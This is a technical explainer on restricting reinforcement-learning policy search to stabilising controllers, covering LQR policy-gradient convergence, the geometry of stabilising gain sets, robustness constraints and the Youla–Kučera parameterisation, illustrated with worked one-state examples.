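# Constraining policy search to stabilising controllers for safe learning in dynamical systems

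## What does it mean to search only among stabilising controllers?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it, such as an autopilot or the software that keeps a legged robot upright. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from a model of the system. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm finds the rule by trial and error, running one candidate after another and keeping the changes that improve a score. Some candidates make the system diverge, meaning its motion grows until a motor reaches its limit or a part breaks. Searching only among stabilising controllers means removing those candidates beforehand, so that the algorithm tries only rules that can be proved to keep the system stable.

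Control engineers call the system the plant. Its state x is the set of numbers that describes its present condition, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The input u is the controller's command, and the disturbance w covers whatever else pushes on the plant, from gusts of wind to errors in the model. Time usually runs in steps, and a function f gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

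A feedback controller computes the input u from the current state, and the controller and plant together form the closed loop. Open-loop control instead applies a sequence of inputs fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning uses different terms for most of these concepts. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) matches the two sets of terms: a policy is a controller, an action is an input, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

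A policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A simple controller may have one, and a neural network has thousands or more. The cost J(θ) adds up, over a run, how far the plant strayed from its target and how much effort the controller spent. Policy gradient methods lower this cost by moving the parameters a little way down its slope, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, write the update as

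θ(new) = θ − α ∇J(θ)

where ∇J is the slope and α the step size. A learner without a model has to estimate the slope, typically by perturbing its actions or parameters at random and comparing the costs of the resulting runs.

### A plant with one state

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what matters:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

With no control and no disturbance, x grows by 20 per cent at every step. Let the controller push back in proportion to the state, u = −k x, where the gain k is the only policy parameter. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t) + w(t), so each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k. The state dies away exactly when |1.2 − k| is below 1, which puts k between 0.2 and 2.2. These are the values of x for two choices of k, starting from x = 1 without disturbance:

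| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| k = 0.7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The controller with k = 0.1 pushes in the right direction but too weakly, and its run looks fairly harmless for the first few steps. Pushing too hard also fails. At k = 2.3 the multiplier is −1.1, so the state overshoots zero at every step and the swings grow. Starting from rest under a steady disturbance of 0.1, the state settles at 0.2 with k = 0.7, but with k = 0.1 it passes 1.5 by the tenth step and keeps growing.

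Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, study the general form of this plant, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t). With several states, k becomes a matrix K and the plant becomes x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t). K then stabilises the plant exactly when every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude below 1. The stabilising matrices no longer form an interval, and the average of two of them can fail to stabilise, which is one reason restricting the search is not straightforward.

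For the cost, take the sum of x² + u² over an endless run from x = 1 without disturbance. For any k in the stable interval it comes to

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

and outside the interval it is infinite. A policy-gradient learner at k = 0.7 might try k = 0.65 and k = 0.75, find costs of about 2.04 and 1.96, and estimate a slope of −0.8. With a step size of 0.1 it moves to k = 0.78, close to the best value of about 0.79.

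### Three definitions of stability

An equilibrium is a state in which the undisturbed closed loop stays put; in the example it is x = 0. Asymptotic stability means that trajectories starting near the equilibrium remain near it and converge to it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, express this as a bound on the distance from the equilibrium x̄:

|x(t) − x̄| ≤ β(|x(0) − x̄|, t) whenever |x(0) − x̄| < r

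Here r is some positive radius, and β is a function that increases with the initial distance and falls to zero over time. For k = 0.7, β is the initial distance times 0.5^t. This definition does not include disturbances.

Finite-gain stability brings them in, by limiting the size of the response relative to the size of the disturbance:

‖x‖ ≤ γ ‖w‖ + κ(x(0))

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares over the run, and the bound must hold for runs of every length. The gain is γ, and κ allows for the starting state. In the example, the smallest possible γ is 1/(1 − |1.2 − k|), which is 2 for k = 0.7 and 10 for k = 0.3. Both controllers stabilise the plant, but the worst-case disturbance produces a response five times as large when k = 0.3.

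Contraction compares two runs with each other. If x and x′ start from different states and receive the same inputs, disturbances included, then

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ C ρᵗ |x(0) − x′(0)|

for some constant C and some ρ below 1. The closed loop forgets where it started, at an exponential rate. No equilibrium enters the formula, so contraction also makes sense for a robot that follows a moving target and never comes to rest.

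For linear plants like the example, the three properties are equivalent, so it hardly matters which one a proof uses, but for nonlinear plants the choice matters a good deal. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that learned controllers need contraction or something close to it because they have to behave well under conditions absent from the training data, whereas most older results guarantee only asymptotic or finite-gain stability around one known equilibrium. The weaker properties may well be enough for a plant that only has to hold one setpoint.

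### Local and global guarantees

Real motors have limits, so suppose that the input in the example can never exceed 1 in either direction, and that the controller with k = 0.7 applies the limit whenever its formula gives a larger value. From x = 4.9 the state falls slowly, to 4.88 and then 4.86, and the controller takes about twenty steps to come off its limit. From x = 5.1 the state goes to 5.12, then 5.14, and never returns. No controller could bring it back, because beyond x = 5 the plant's own growth of 0.2x exceeds the largest possible input.

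The closed loop's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns to its equilibrium, here every state strictly between −5 and 5. A local guarantee covers starting states in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and a global one covers all of them. The limited plant has only a local guarantee, and it meets only one of the three definitions. Zero is asymptotically stable, but the closed loop has no finite gain, because a single disturbance of 5.1 from rest makes the state diverge. It also does not contract, because trajectories from 4.9 and 5.1 separate.

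In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, the control engineer Gunter Stein pointed out that no controller with bounded authority can stabilise an unstable linear plant globally. His example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable by design. In simulation, it responded normally to small commands. Larger commands made its control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than that made the simulated aircraft diverge.

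Simulating every starting state is impossible, so stability proofs generally use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(x) that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies it to the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. If one step of the closed loop lowers V from every state in this set except the equilibrium, then every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the equilibrium, so it is enough to check one step from each state. In the example without an input limit, one step multiplies V(x) = x² by (1.2 − k)², which is 0.25 for k = 0.7, so V falls, and 1.21 for k = 0.1, so V grows. With the input limit and k = 0.7, V still falls from every nonzero state between −5 and 5, so any smaller interval centred on zero passes the test.

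There is a recipe for finding V for linear plants, but Vernade and colleagues describe the general task as hard work that demands skill and experience. A poor choice of V may certify only a small part of the true region of attraction. Calling a nonlinear controller "stabilising" is therefore incomplete without specifying the sense of stability and the starting states for which it holds. Schoellig and colleagues, for instance, mean local stability unless they state otherwise.

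### Stability during training and after it

A divergent run in a game or simulator means a bad score and a reset, but on hardware it can break the machine. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave this as the main reason why reinforcement learning, despite its success in games, was rarely used on physical systems outside universities: the algorithms aim for a good policy in the long run, and the policies along the way may be unsafe. Standard methods don't protect against this. In their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

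The damage an unstable trial can do depends on the plant. Stein recounted the loss of a prototype of the Saab Gripen, another aircraft unstable by design, which crashed on landing in 1989. Press reports blamed unstable behaviour of its control laws once the control surfaces reached their rate limits, though the official findings were still pending when he spoke. Human engineers had designed those control laws, so the crash is evidence about unstable closed loops and not about learning, but it does show that a single bad run can destroy an aircraft. There may also be no time to step in, since at the X-29's fastest divergence rate a small deviation doubles in roughly an eighth of a second.

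Cheaper robots have had milder problems, and the evidence from them is more mixed. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kg that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. The team cut the opening phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. A leg still broke during one of the learning experiments, though a missing screw may have contributed, and during development feet wore down, hip covers fractured and leg housings cracked. Most of this was wear from impacts and loads, which a proof of stability would not have prevented, and the team dealt with it mainly by making the robot sturdier.

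A learner can run many unstable controllers before it finds a good one. If a learner in the running example starts at k = 0 and works its way up to 0.79, it ends with an excellent controller, but every trial it ran below k = 0.2 diverged. Probing runs count too, because a learner whose current policy is stable at k = 0.22 runs an unstable controller when it tests a gain 0.05 lower.

A method can also protect training without proving that the resulting policy is stable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a method in which a recovery controller intervenes while a walking robot learns, so that the robot falls less often. This makes training safer but doesn't change what the deployed policy can do. If the recovery controller prevents a fall, that is no evidence that the policy would have stayed upright alone. The experiments were all in simulation, so any reduction in hardware damage is still a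 projection. Someone who wants stability both during and after training has to require each separately. Even then, stability doesn't guarantee safety, since a stable closed loop can cross a forbidden limit on its way back to rest.

### Three ways to restrict the search

One approach uses the cost to keep the learner away from instability. In problems like the running example, the cost grows without limit towards the edge of the stable set, and Hu and colleagues explain how gradient updates can use this barrier to stay inside. Another approach parameterises the controller so that every setting of the parameters is stabilising. Barbara and colleagues do this by adding a freely chosen stable system, the Youla parameter, to a known controller. The remaining option is to check each update and correct it where necessary. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*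 (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) does this by projecting every gradient step onto a set of network weights that sampled trials indicate to be safe.

The plant with one state illustrates all three. The cost rises from about 2 at k = 0.7 to 52 at k = 0.21, near the edge of the stable interval, so a learner that takes small enough steps down the cost's slope keeps k inside the interval. Writing k = 1.2 + tanh(θ) builds stability in. Because tanh takes values strictly between −1 and 1, every real θ gives a gain between 0.2 and 2.2, and the learner can change θ freely. Checking and correcting means shortening any step that would carry k out of the interval.

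The last two constructions use the interval itself, which can't be computed without knowing the plant's growth factor of 1.2. Published methods also rely on starting assumptions. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, whose proof belongs to the cost-based approach, assume a known stabilising gain, and Cao and colleagues start from a stabilising backup controller. Barbara and colleagues require either a stabilising base controller or a plant that is already stable.

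## Does ordinary policy gradient stay among stabilising controllers?

Policy gradient has no built-in rule against unstable controllers. Whether it stays among the stabilising ones depends on the shape of the cost and the length of the steps. The case that theorists understand best is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It pairs a linear plant and a gain matrix K with a cost that adds up a quadratic penalty over an endless run, averaged over random starting states:

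J(K) = E Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu), summed from t = 0 to infinity

The matrix Q weights deviation from the target, and R weights control effort. In the running example both are 1. An engineer who knows A and B does not need learning here, because a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives the best K directly. For the one-state plant it reduces to p² = 1.44p + 1. The positive root, p ≈ 1.952, is the lowest possible cost from x = 1, and the best gain is 1.2p/(1 + p) ≈ 0.794. LQR is a convenient test for policy gradient because the exact answer is known.

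### Why the cost acts as a barrier

In the running example each step multiplies the penalty by (1.2 − k)², so the cost is a geometric series:

J(k) = (1 + k²)(1 + (1.2 − k)² + (1.2 − k)⁴ + …) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

At k = 0.2 the multiplier reaches 1, so the terms stop shrinking and the sum is infinite. The cost is 10.9 at k = 0.25 and rises to about 520 at k = 0.201.

With more states, the cost also goes to infinity as an eigenvalue of A − BK approaches magnitude 1. Hu and colleagues call a cost coercive if it goes to infinity both at the edge of the stabilising set and as the gains themselves go to infinity. They show that this keeps gradient descent inside the stabilising set if the steps are small enough. Suppose the learner starts from a stabilising K₀. The controllers whose cost is no higher than that of K₀ form a closed and bounded set, which keeps some distance from the edge.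 Within this set, the curvature of the cost has a largest value, L. A gradient step with a step size of at most 1/L can't raise the cost, so the next controller is in the set too. The same argument applies to every later step, so the learner doesn't need to check for stability along the way.

### When a step is too long

The barrier can also cause instability, because the cost is so steep near the boundary that one gradient step can overshoot the whole stable interval. At k = 0.25 the slope is about −207. With a step size of 0.01, the learner moves by 2.07 to k ≈ 2.32, beyond the far end of the interval, where the state changes sign and grows by 12 per cent in magnitude at every step. With a step size of 0.001, it moves to k ≈ 0.457, and the cost falls from 10.9 to 2.7.

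Policy gradient can leave the stabilising set even if its first step stays inside. With a step size of 0.009, the first step reaches k ≈ 2.12, which still stabilises the plant but has a cost of about 34. The slope of the cost there is about +405, so the second step goes to k ≈ −1.5, which does not stabilise the plant.

For a start at k = 0.25, L is about 8,300, so the guarantee covers step sizes up to 0.00012. This limit is pessimistic, since a step size of 0.001 also works. For a start at k = 0.7, L is about 10, and the guarantee covers step sizes up to about 0.1. A fixed step size that is safe near the edge therefore makes learning very slow near the optimum. At 0.001, the learner needs about 400 further steps to come within 0.01 of the best gain.

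### The convergence theorem

A learner that never leaves the stabilising set might still get stuck at a poor controller inside it, since the LQR cost is not convex in K. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that this does not happen. The key is a property called gradient domination:

J(K) − J(K*) ≤ λ ‖∇J(K)‖²

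Here K* is the best controller and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. The slope is zero only where the cost is lowest. In the running example λ is about 1.2, so a controller where the slope is 0.1 has a cost within 0.012 of the lowest.

By their theorem, gradient descent converges to the best K, and the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The starting controller must have a finite cost, which means that it already stabilises the plant (finding one is a separate problem). The step size must be constant and small enough, and the largest allowed value shrinks as the starting cost rises. Q and R must be positive definite, so that every deviation and every command adds to the cost.

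The last condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the random starting states must cover every direction of the state space. For example, suppose a system consists of two separate copies of the one-state plant, each with its own gain, and every run starts from x = (1, 0). The second state never leaves zero, so the second gain has no effect on the cost. That gain could be 0, which would let the slightest disturbance to the second state grow without limit, and the cost would be the same. Starting in all directions, or adding noise that reaches every state, makes the cost reflect this instability.

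The theorem also covers the Gauss–Newton method, which rescales the slope using extra information about the closed loop. With a suitable constant it becomes a classic algorithm, policy iteration, and in the running example each update is

k(new) = 1.2 J(k) / (1 + J(k))

Starting from k = 0.25, the formula gives gains of 1.10, then 0.83, then 0.794. It can't overshoot in this plant because J is at least 1, which always keeps the gain it gives between 0.6 and 1.2.

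Fazel and colleagues analyse a version of policy gradient for a learner without a model. It adds random perturbations of a fixed size to K, runs each perturbed controller for a limited time and estimates the gradient from the resulting costs. With enough sufficiently long runs and small enough perturbations, it converges with high probability, which is a weaker guarantee than the one for exact gradients. Hu and colleagues point out that the perturbed controllers must also stabilise the plant, that errors in the estimated gradient affect whether the updated controllers remain stabilising, and that an ill-conditioned plant may need very many samples.

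Extensions have mostly stayed close to the linear case. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) covers nearly LQR problems, and Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe's 2026 analysis covers policies built from ReLU units, a common neural-network component, on the scalar plant.

### Is the stabilising set in one piece?

A learner that takes small steps and stays among stabilising controllers can only reach those connected to its starting point by a continuous path of stabilising controllers. For state feedback, such a path always exists, even though the set of stabilising controllers is not convex. Consider a plant with two states in which the next state equals the input, x(t+1) = u(t). A controller that sets the first input to −4 times the second state and the second input to zero brings any state to rest in two steps. So does its mirror image,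 which sets the first input to zero and the second input to −4 times the first state. The average of these two controllers makes the state double in size at every step. But the learner can get from one to the other by moving the first controller's gain from −4 to 0, then moving the other gain from 0 to −4, and every controller on that route stabilises the plant.

Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, give a short general proof for continuous-time plants. These obey dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and they are stable when every eigenvalue of A − BK has a negative real part. K stabilises such a plant exactly when some positive definite matrix P makes

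(A − BK)P + P(A − BK)ᵀ

negative definite. The product KP makes this condition awkward, so the proof gives it a name of its own, Y = KP. The condition is then linear in P and Y, and the pairs that satisfy it form a convex set. A straight line joins any two of these pairs, and K = YP⁻¹ turns the line into a continuous path of stabilising controllers. Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, show that the set is connected in discrete time too.

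Things get worse when the controller receives only a measurement y and not the whole state. Static output feedback multiplies the current measurement by a fixed gain, u = −ky, and the gains that work can fall into separate pieces. One plant for which this happens is

x‴ + x″ + x′ − 2x = u, with y = x″ + x′ + 6x

where primes denote time derivatives. The closed loop is x‴ + (1 + k)x″ + (1 + k)x′ + (6k − 2)x = 0. The Routh–Hurwitz test, which decides stability from such coefficients, requires k > 1/3 and (k − 1)(k − 3) > 0. Gains between 1/3 and 1 therefore stabilise the plant, gains from 1 to 3 fail, and gains above 3 work again. A learner that starts at k = 0.5 and takes small steps will never try k = 4, whatever its cost.

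For discrete-time plants with one input and one measurement, *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) shows that the set of stabilising gains has at most half as many pieces as the plant has states, rounded up. The number can be much larger in decentralised control, where each input may respond only to certain states. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) describes a family of plants for which the number of pieces grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, with at least 5 pieces for four states and at least 10,946 for twenty.

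These pieces are a practical obstacle. On a four-state plant of this kind, *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) reports five different local solutions from 1,000 random starting controllers. Its partial remedy is to add artificial damping to the model and follow each solution as the damping increases. All the inferior solutions disappeared at modest damping, leaving only one. For decentralised problems in general, the results that Hu and colleagues survey guarantee only a stationary point, where the slope is zero in the directions the decentralised structure allows.

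### Controllers with memory

Giving the controller an internal state ξ avoids most of this fragmentation. Zheng and colleagues prove that if ξ has as many components as the plant's state, which makes the controller full-order, the stabilising controllers form at most two pieces. Their example is the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, with y = x and the controller

dξ/dt = Aξ + By, u = Cξ

where A, B and C are now three numbers belonging to the controller. The closed-loop matrix has rows (1, C) and (B, A). It is stable when its trace, 1 + A, is negative and its determinant, A − BC, is positive, so stability needs A < −1 and BC < A. The product BC must then be negative, which leaves two pieces, one with B positive and C negative and one with the signs reversed. Crossing between them would take B through zero, where the measurement no longer reaches the controller and nothing holds the plant.

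This split does no harm. Replacing ξ by −ξ reverses the signs of B and C without changing how commands depend on measurements, so every controller in one piece has an equivalent in the other. Such equivalents exist whenever the set has two pieces. The set is always connected if the plant is stable on its own, or if the command may also depend directly on the current measurement, as in u = Cξ + Dy.

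The cost in linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control causes more trouble because it can have saddle points, where the slope is zero although better controllers lie nearby. LQG is the counterpart of LQR for a hidden state. Gaussian noise disturbs both the plant and the measurements, and the learner minimises the long-run average of the quadratic penalty. For example, in the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u with unit noise and unit weights, a controller with B = C = 0 does nothing and has a cost of 0.5. The slope there is zero for every negative A, so a learner that starts there never moves. Small changes to B and C in the same direction raise the cost, but small changes in opposite directions lower it, towards an optimum of about 0.485.

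Random noise in the updates usually moves a learner away from such a point. But Zheng and colleagues also construct a two-state plant with a stationary point where all second derivatives vanish, and the standard results on escaping saddles don't cover that case. Gradient domination also can't hold over the whole set, because no λ satisfies the inequality at a point where the gradient is zero but the cost is suboptimal. Researchers are still studying this property, for instance in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025).

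A controller is minimal if the measurements can influence every part of its internal state and every part of that state influences the command. In LQG, every stationary point that is a minimal full-order controller is globally optimal, so a learner that converges to one has found the best controller. Nothing guarantees that it converges, though, and for some plants the optimal controller is not minimal, so this result can't be used to confirm that it is optimal.

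The cost barrier can also fail, because the cost can stay finite as a controller approaches the edge of the stabilising set. On the same stable plant, the controller A = 0, B = −ε, C = ε is stabilising for every nonzero ε and has cost (1 + 3ε² + ε⁴)/2. As ε shrinks to 0, the cost tends to 0.5, while the controller approaches a limit where its internal state no longer decays. The cost remains finite because that internal state becomes disconnected from the plant. A falling cost therefore no longer proves that the next controller is stabilising.

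### What robustness constraints change

Engineers often want a margin for model errors as well as a low average cost. An H-infinity constraint provides this margin by keeping the closed loop's gain, its worst-case response to disturbances, below a limit γ. The closed loop then remains stable under any model error with gain below 1/γ.

The learner now has to stay inside a smaller set, but the quadratic cost does not stop it from leaving. In the running example, limiting the gain 1/(1 − |1.2 − k|) to 1.5 restricts k to between 0.867 and 1.533. The quadratic cost is only 1.97 at k = 0.867 and keeps falling towards k = 0.794, so gradient descent crosses the limit. The plant remains stable but loses part of the margin the engineer asked for.

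Hu and colleagues describe the same weakness in mixed H2/H-infinity design, which minimises an upper bound on the average cost under a constraint of this type. They address it by changing the update. Gauss–Newton and natural policy gradient, which adjusts the gradient for how strongly the runs excite each direction of the state, keep every controller inside the robust set if the step size stays within an explicit bound. Both also reach the global optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that plain gradient descent stays inside the set.

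Minimising the worst-case response itself restores the barrier but introduces kinks. With control effort included, the worst-case cost in the example is √(1 + k²)/(1 − |1.2 − k|), which is infinite at both ends of the stable interval. Its minimum is at k = 1.2, the corner of the absolute value, where the slope jumps from about −0.8 to +2.3. A learner with a fixed step size keeps stepping back and forth across this corner. Goldstein's subgradient method combines slopes from a small neighbourhood that shrinks over time. It provably stays among the stabilising controllers and reaches the global optimum, but how many samples a model-free version needs was still an open question in 2022.

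### When the barrier disappears

In practice, reinforcement learning often uses costs that are finite even for unstable controllers. Training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so the cost is a sum of finitely many terms and is finite for every k. Many algorithms also discount future penalties, multiplying the one at step t by δᵗ for some δ below 1. In the running example, the discounted cost is finite whenever δ(1.2 − k)² is below 1, which can hold for an unstable closed loop if it diverges slowly enough.

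Sometimes this matters only during training. With δ = 0.5 the best gain is about 0.54, which stabilises the plant, although a learner can pass through unstable gains on its way there. If control effort is ten times as expensive, so that the penalty is x² + 10u², the optimum itself can be unstable:

| Cost | Gains with finite cost | Best gain | Multiplier per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless run, no discount | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
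| Endless run, δ = 0.9 | 0.15 to 2.25 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Endless run, δ = 0.5 | −0.21 to 2.61 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| Three steps, no discount | all | 0.12 | 1.08 |

In the last two rows, perfect optimisation produces a controller under which the state grows. Over three steps, the objective penalises growth of 8 per cent per step less than the control effort needed to stop it. Discount factors as low as 0.5 are unusual, so the failure with a three-step horizon is probably the more realistic of the two.

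Losing the barrier can help when no stabilising controller is known at the start. Fazel and colleagues suggest a finite horizon as the simplest way to avoid needing one, and Hu and colleagues cite methods that find one by starting with a discount and gradually removing it. Fazel and colleagues note that their own model-free algorithm also estimates costs from runs of limited length, and their proof requires those runs to be long enough that the estimates are close to the infinite-horizon values.

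An endless horizon doesn't help if the penalty itself tolerates divergence. Suppose effort costs u² but displacement earns 0.04x², as it might in a process that brings in more money the harder it runs. For stabilising gains the total comes to

J(k) = (k + 0.2) / (2.2 − k)

which falls smoothly to 0.2 as k approaches 0.2 from above. Just beyond that edge, the earnings outgrow the cost of the effort and the total falls without limit. Gradient descent with small steps slides down to the edge and across it, from any stabilising start. Hu and colleagues give the general version of this problem, LQR with weights that are not positive definite, where a falling cost no longer ensures stability. How often economic costs and short horizons mislead learners in practice is a matter for experiments.

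## How can every linear controller in the search be made stabilising?

Ordinary policy gradient stays among stabilising controllers only if the cost function rises steeply enough near the edge of the stabilising set and the steps are small enough. The Youla–Kučera parameterisation removes the need for both conditions. The learner keeps a stabilising base controller fixed and adjusts a second system, Q, which adds a correction to the base controller's command. Q's input is the difference between the measurements and the predictions of a plant model. If the plant is linear and the model exact, every stable linear Q gives a stable closed loop, and every stabilising linear controller corresponds to some stable Q.

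### The one-state plant again

Take x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with a base gain of 0.7. Once the controller has measured x(t), it can work out the disturbance that has just acted on the plant:

w(t−1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1) − u(t−1)

For the first step, count the starting state as a disturbance, w(−1) = x(0). The simplest possible Q multiplies the latest disturbance by a number q, so that

u(t) = −0.7 x(t) + q w(t−1)

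and the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t) + q w(t−1)

The parameter q multiplies a disturbance, not the state, so the state still halves at every step and the closed loop is stable for every real q. Adding q x(t) to the command instead would give x(t+1) = (0.5 + q) x(t) + w(t), which is stable only for q between −1.5 and 0.5.

After a single unit disturbance, the state goes to 1, then to 0.5 + q, and then halves at every step. With q = −0.5, the disturbance is gone after one step, as under the direct law u = −1.2x. With q = 100, the state jumps to 100.5 before it starts to shrink, so the system is still stable but the controller performs badly.

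In terms of measured quantities, the command is (q − 0.7) x(t) − 1.2q x(t−1) − q u(t−1). For q above 1 or below −1, this controller would diverge if run by itself with the measurement held at zero, but the closed loop is stable. A search restricted to controllers that are stable on their own would exclude it.

A longer Q also reacts to older disturbances:

u(t) = −0.7 x(t) + q₀ w(t−1) + q₁ w(t−2) + q₂ w(t−3) + …

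The sequence q₀, q₁, q₂, … is the impulse response of Q, its reaction to one unit disturbance. Any direct law u = −k x fits this form. Under that law the state is the sum of all past disturbances, each shrunk by 1.2 − k for every step since, and the correction to the base command is (0.7 − k) x(t). The coefficients are therefore

qⱼ = (0.7 − k)(1.2 − k)ʲ

| Gain k | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | Closed loop |
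|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.80 | unstable |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.069 | stable |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stable |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.06 | −0.012 | −0.0024 | stable |
| 2.3 | −1.6 | 1.76 | −1.94 | 2.13 | unstable |

For k = 1 the coefficients are −0.3 × 0.2ʲ. In general they decay exactly when |1.2 − k| is below 1, which is the condition for k to stabilise the plant. So requiring a stable Q removes the gains that don't stabilise the plant and keeps all the others.

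### Why a stable Q cannot destabilise the plant

Most controllers don't measure the whole state. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) and the controller receives only y(t) = C x(t) + v(t), where v is measurement noise. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, derive the parameterisation for this case. The first ingredient is an observer, a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant and corrects its estimate x̂ with each measurement:

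x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L ỹ(t), where ỹ(t) = y(t) − C x̂(t)

The differences ỹ are the innovations, and the observer gain L sets how strongly they correct the estimate. The command combines the base feedback with the output of Q:

u(t) = −K x̂(t) + ũ(t), where ũ = Q(ỹ)

The designer must choose K and L so that every eigenvalue of A − BK and of A − LC has magnitude below 1. Such gains exist if the input can influence every unstable motion of the plant and the measurements reveal each one.

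Now subtract the observer's equation from the plant's. The estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t) + w(t) − L v(t)

and the innovations are ỹ = C e + v. The term B u(t) appears in both equations and cancels, so neither the error nor the innovations depend on the command, and in particular they don't depend on ũ. (The observer must receive the full command for this to work, including the part from Q.) The plant's state obeys

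x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + BK e(t) + B ũ(t) + w(t)

Disturbances and noise drive the innovations, the innovations drive Q, and Q drives the state, but the state does not feed back into Q. A chain of stable linear systems without a loop is stable, so the closed loop is stable for every stable Q. If the model is inexact, the cancellation is incomplete, and part of the command reaches the innovations and closes a loop through Q.

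The one-state plant is a special case. If the measurement is exact and L = 1.2, the error and the innovation at each step both equal the last disturbance.

Barbara and colleagues describe Q as reacting to surprises. If nothing disturbs the plant and the observer starts from the correct state, the innovations are zero and Q contributes nothing. A learner can therefore tune Q only on runs that contain disturbances, noise or unknown starting states. Q can also receive signals from outside the loop, such as a target trajectory or a forecast of disturbances, since these don't depend on the command either.

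### Every stabilising controller has its Q

The converse matters because a guarantee is easy to get from a small set of timid controllers. To show that the search leaves out no stabilising linear controller, take any one of them, with internal state ξ:

ξ(t+1) = A_c ξ(t) + B_c y(t), u(t) = C_c ξ(t) + D_c y(t)

The observer can run next to the controller, providing x̂ and ỹ without affecting the command u. To produce the same command, the base feedback would need the correction ũ = u + K x̂. It remains to show that a stable system produces ũ from ỹ.

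Since y = C x̂ + ỹ, the observer and the controller together obey

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L ỹ(t)

ξ(t+1) = A_c ξ(t) + B_c (C x̂(t) + ỹ(t))

u(t) = C_c ξ(t) + D_c (C x̂(t) + ỹ(t))

These are the equations of the original closed loop, with x̂ replacing x, L ỹ replacing the disturbance and ỹ replacing the measurement noise. That loop is stable by assumption, so x̂ and u respond stably to ỹ, and so does ũ. The system that maps ỹ to ũ is the required Q.

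This proof also shows that Q needs at most as many internal states as the plant and controller combined. For the gain k = 1 in the example, the single-state recursion ũ(t) = 0.2 ũ(t−1) − 0.3 w(t−1) produces the infinite impulse response.

The theorem holds for any suitable K and L. Changing the base controller changes which Q represents a given controller, but not which controllers can be represented, so a mediocre base doesn't limit which controllers the learner can eventually find. Wang and colleagues prove both directions for nonlinear Q and nonlinear controllers as well, provided the plant is linear.

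### Why the response is affine in Q

Let d stand for all the disturbances and noise, and z for the resulting states and commands. Then

z = T₀ d + T₁ Q T₂ d

where T₀, T₁ and T₂ are fixed stable systems. T₀ is the response under the base controller alone, T₂ turns disturbances into innovations, and T₁ turns corrections into changes of state and command. The formula is affine in Q, meaning a constant part plus a linear part, so a mixture of two Qs gives the same mixture of their responses.

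Gains do not mix this way. The two mirror-image controllers described earlier for the two-state plant x(t+1) = u(t) both stabilise it, but their average does not. That plant is stable by itself, so the base controller can be zero. Each of the two controllers then corresponds to a Q that applies that controller's gain of −4 to the latest disturbance instead of the state. The average of these Qs sets each input to −2 times the other component of the latest disturbance, so a single disturbance affects the state for two steps and then vanishes.

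In *Q-Parameterization*, a lecture on the continuous-time version, Megretski (2004) points out that the closed-loop response and the stability condition are highly nonlinear in the controller's own matrices, but that any optimisation problem that is convex in the closed-loop response becomes relatively easy when expressed in terms of Q. A convex problem has no inferior local minima where a learner could get stuck. Quadratic costs, limits on worst-case gain and limits on the size of states or commands are all convex in the closed-loop response.

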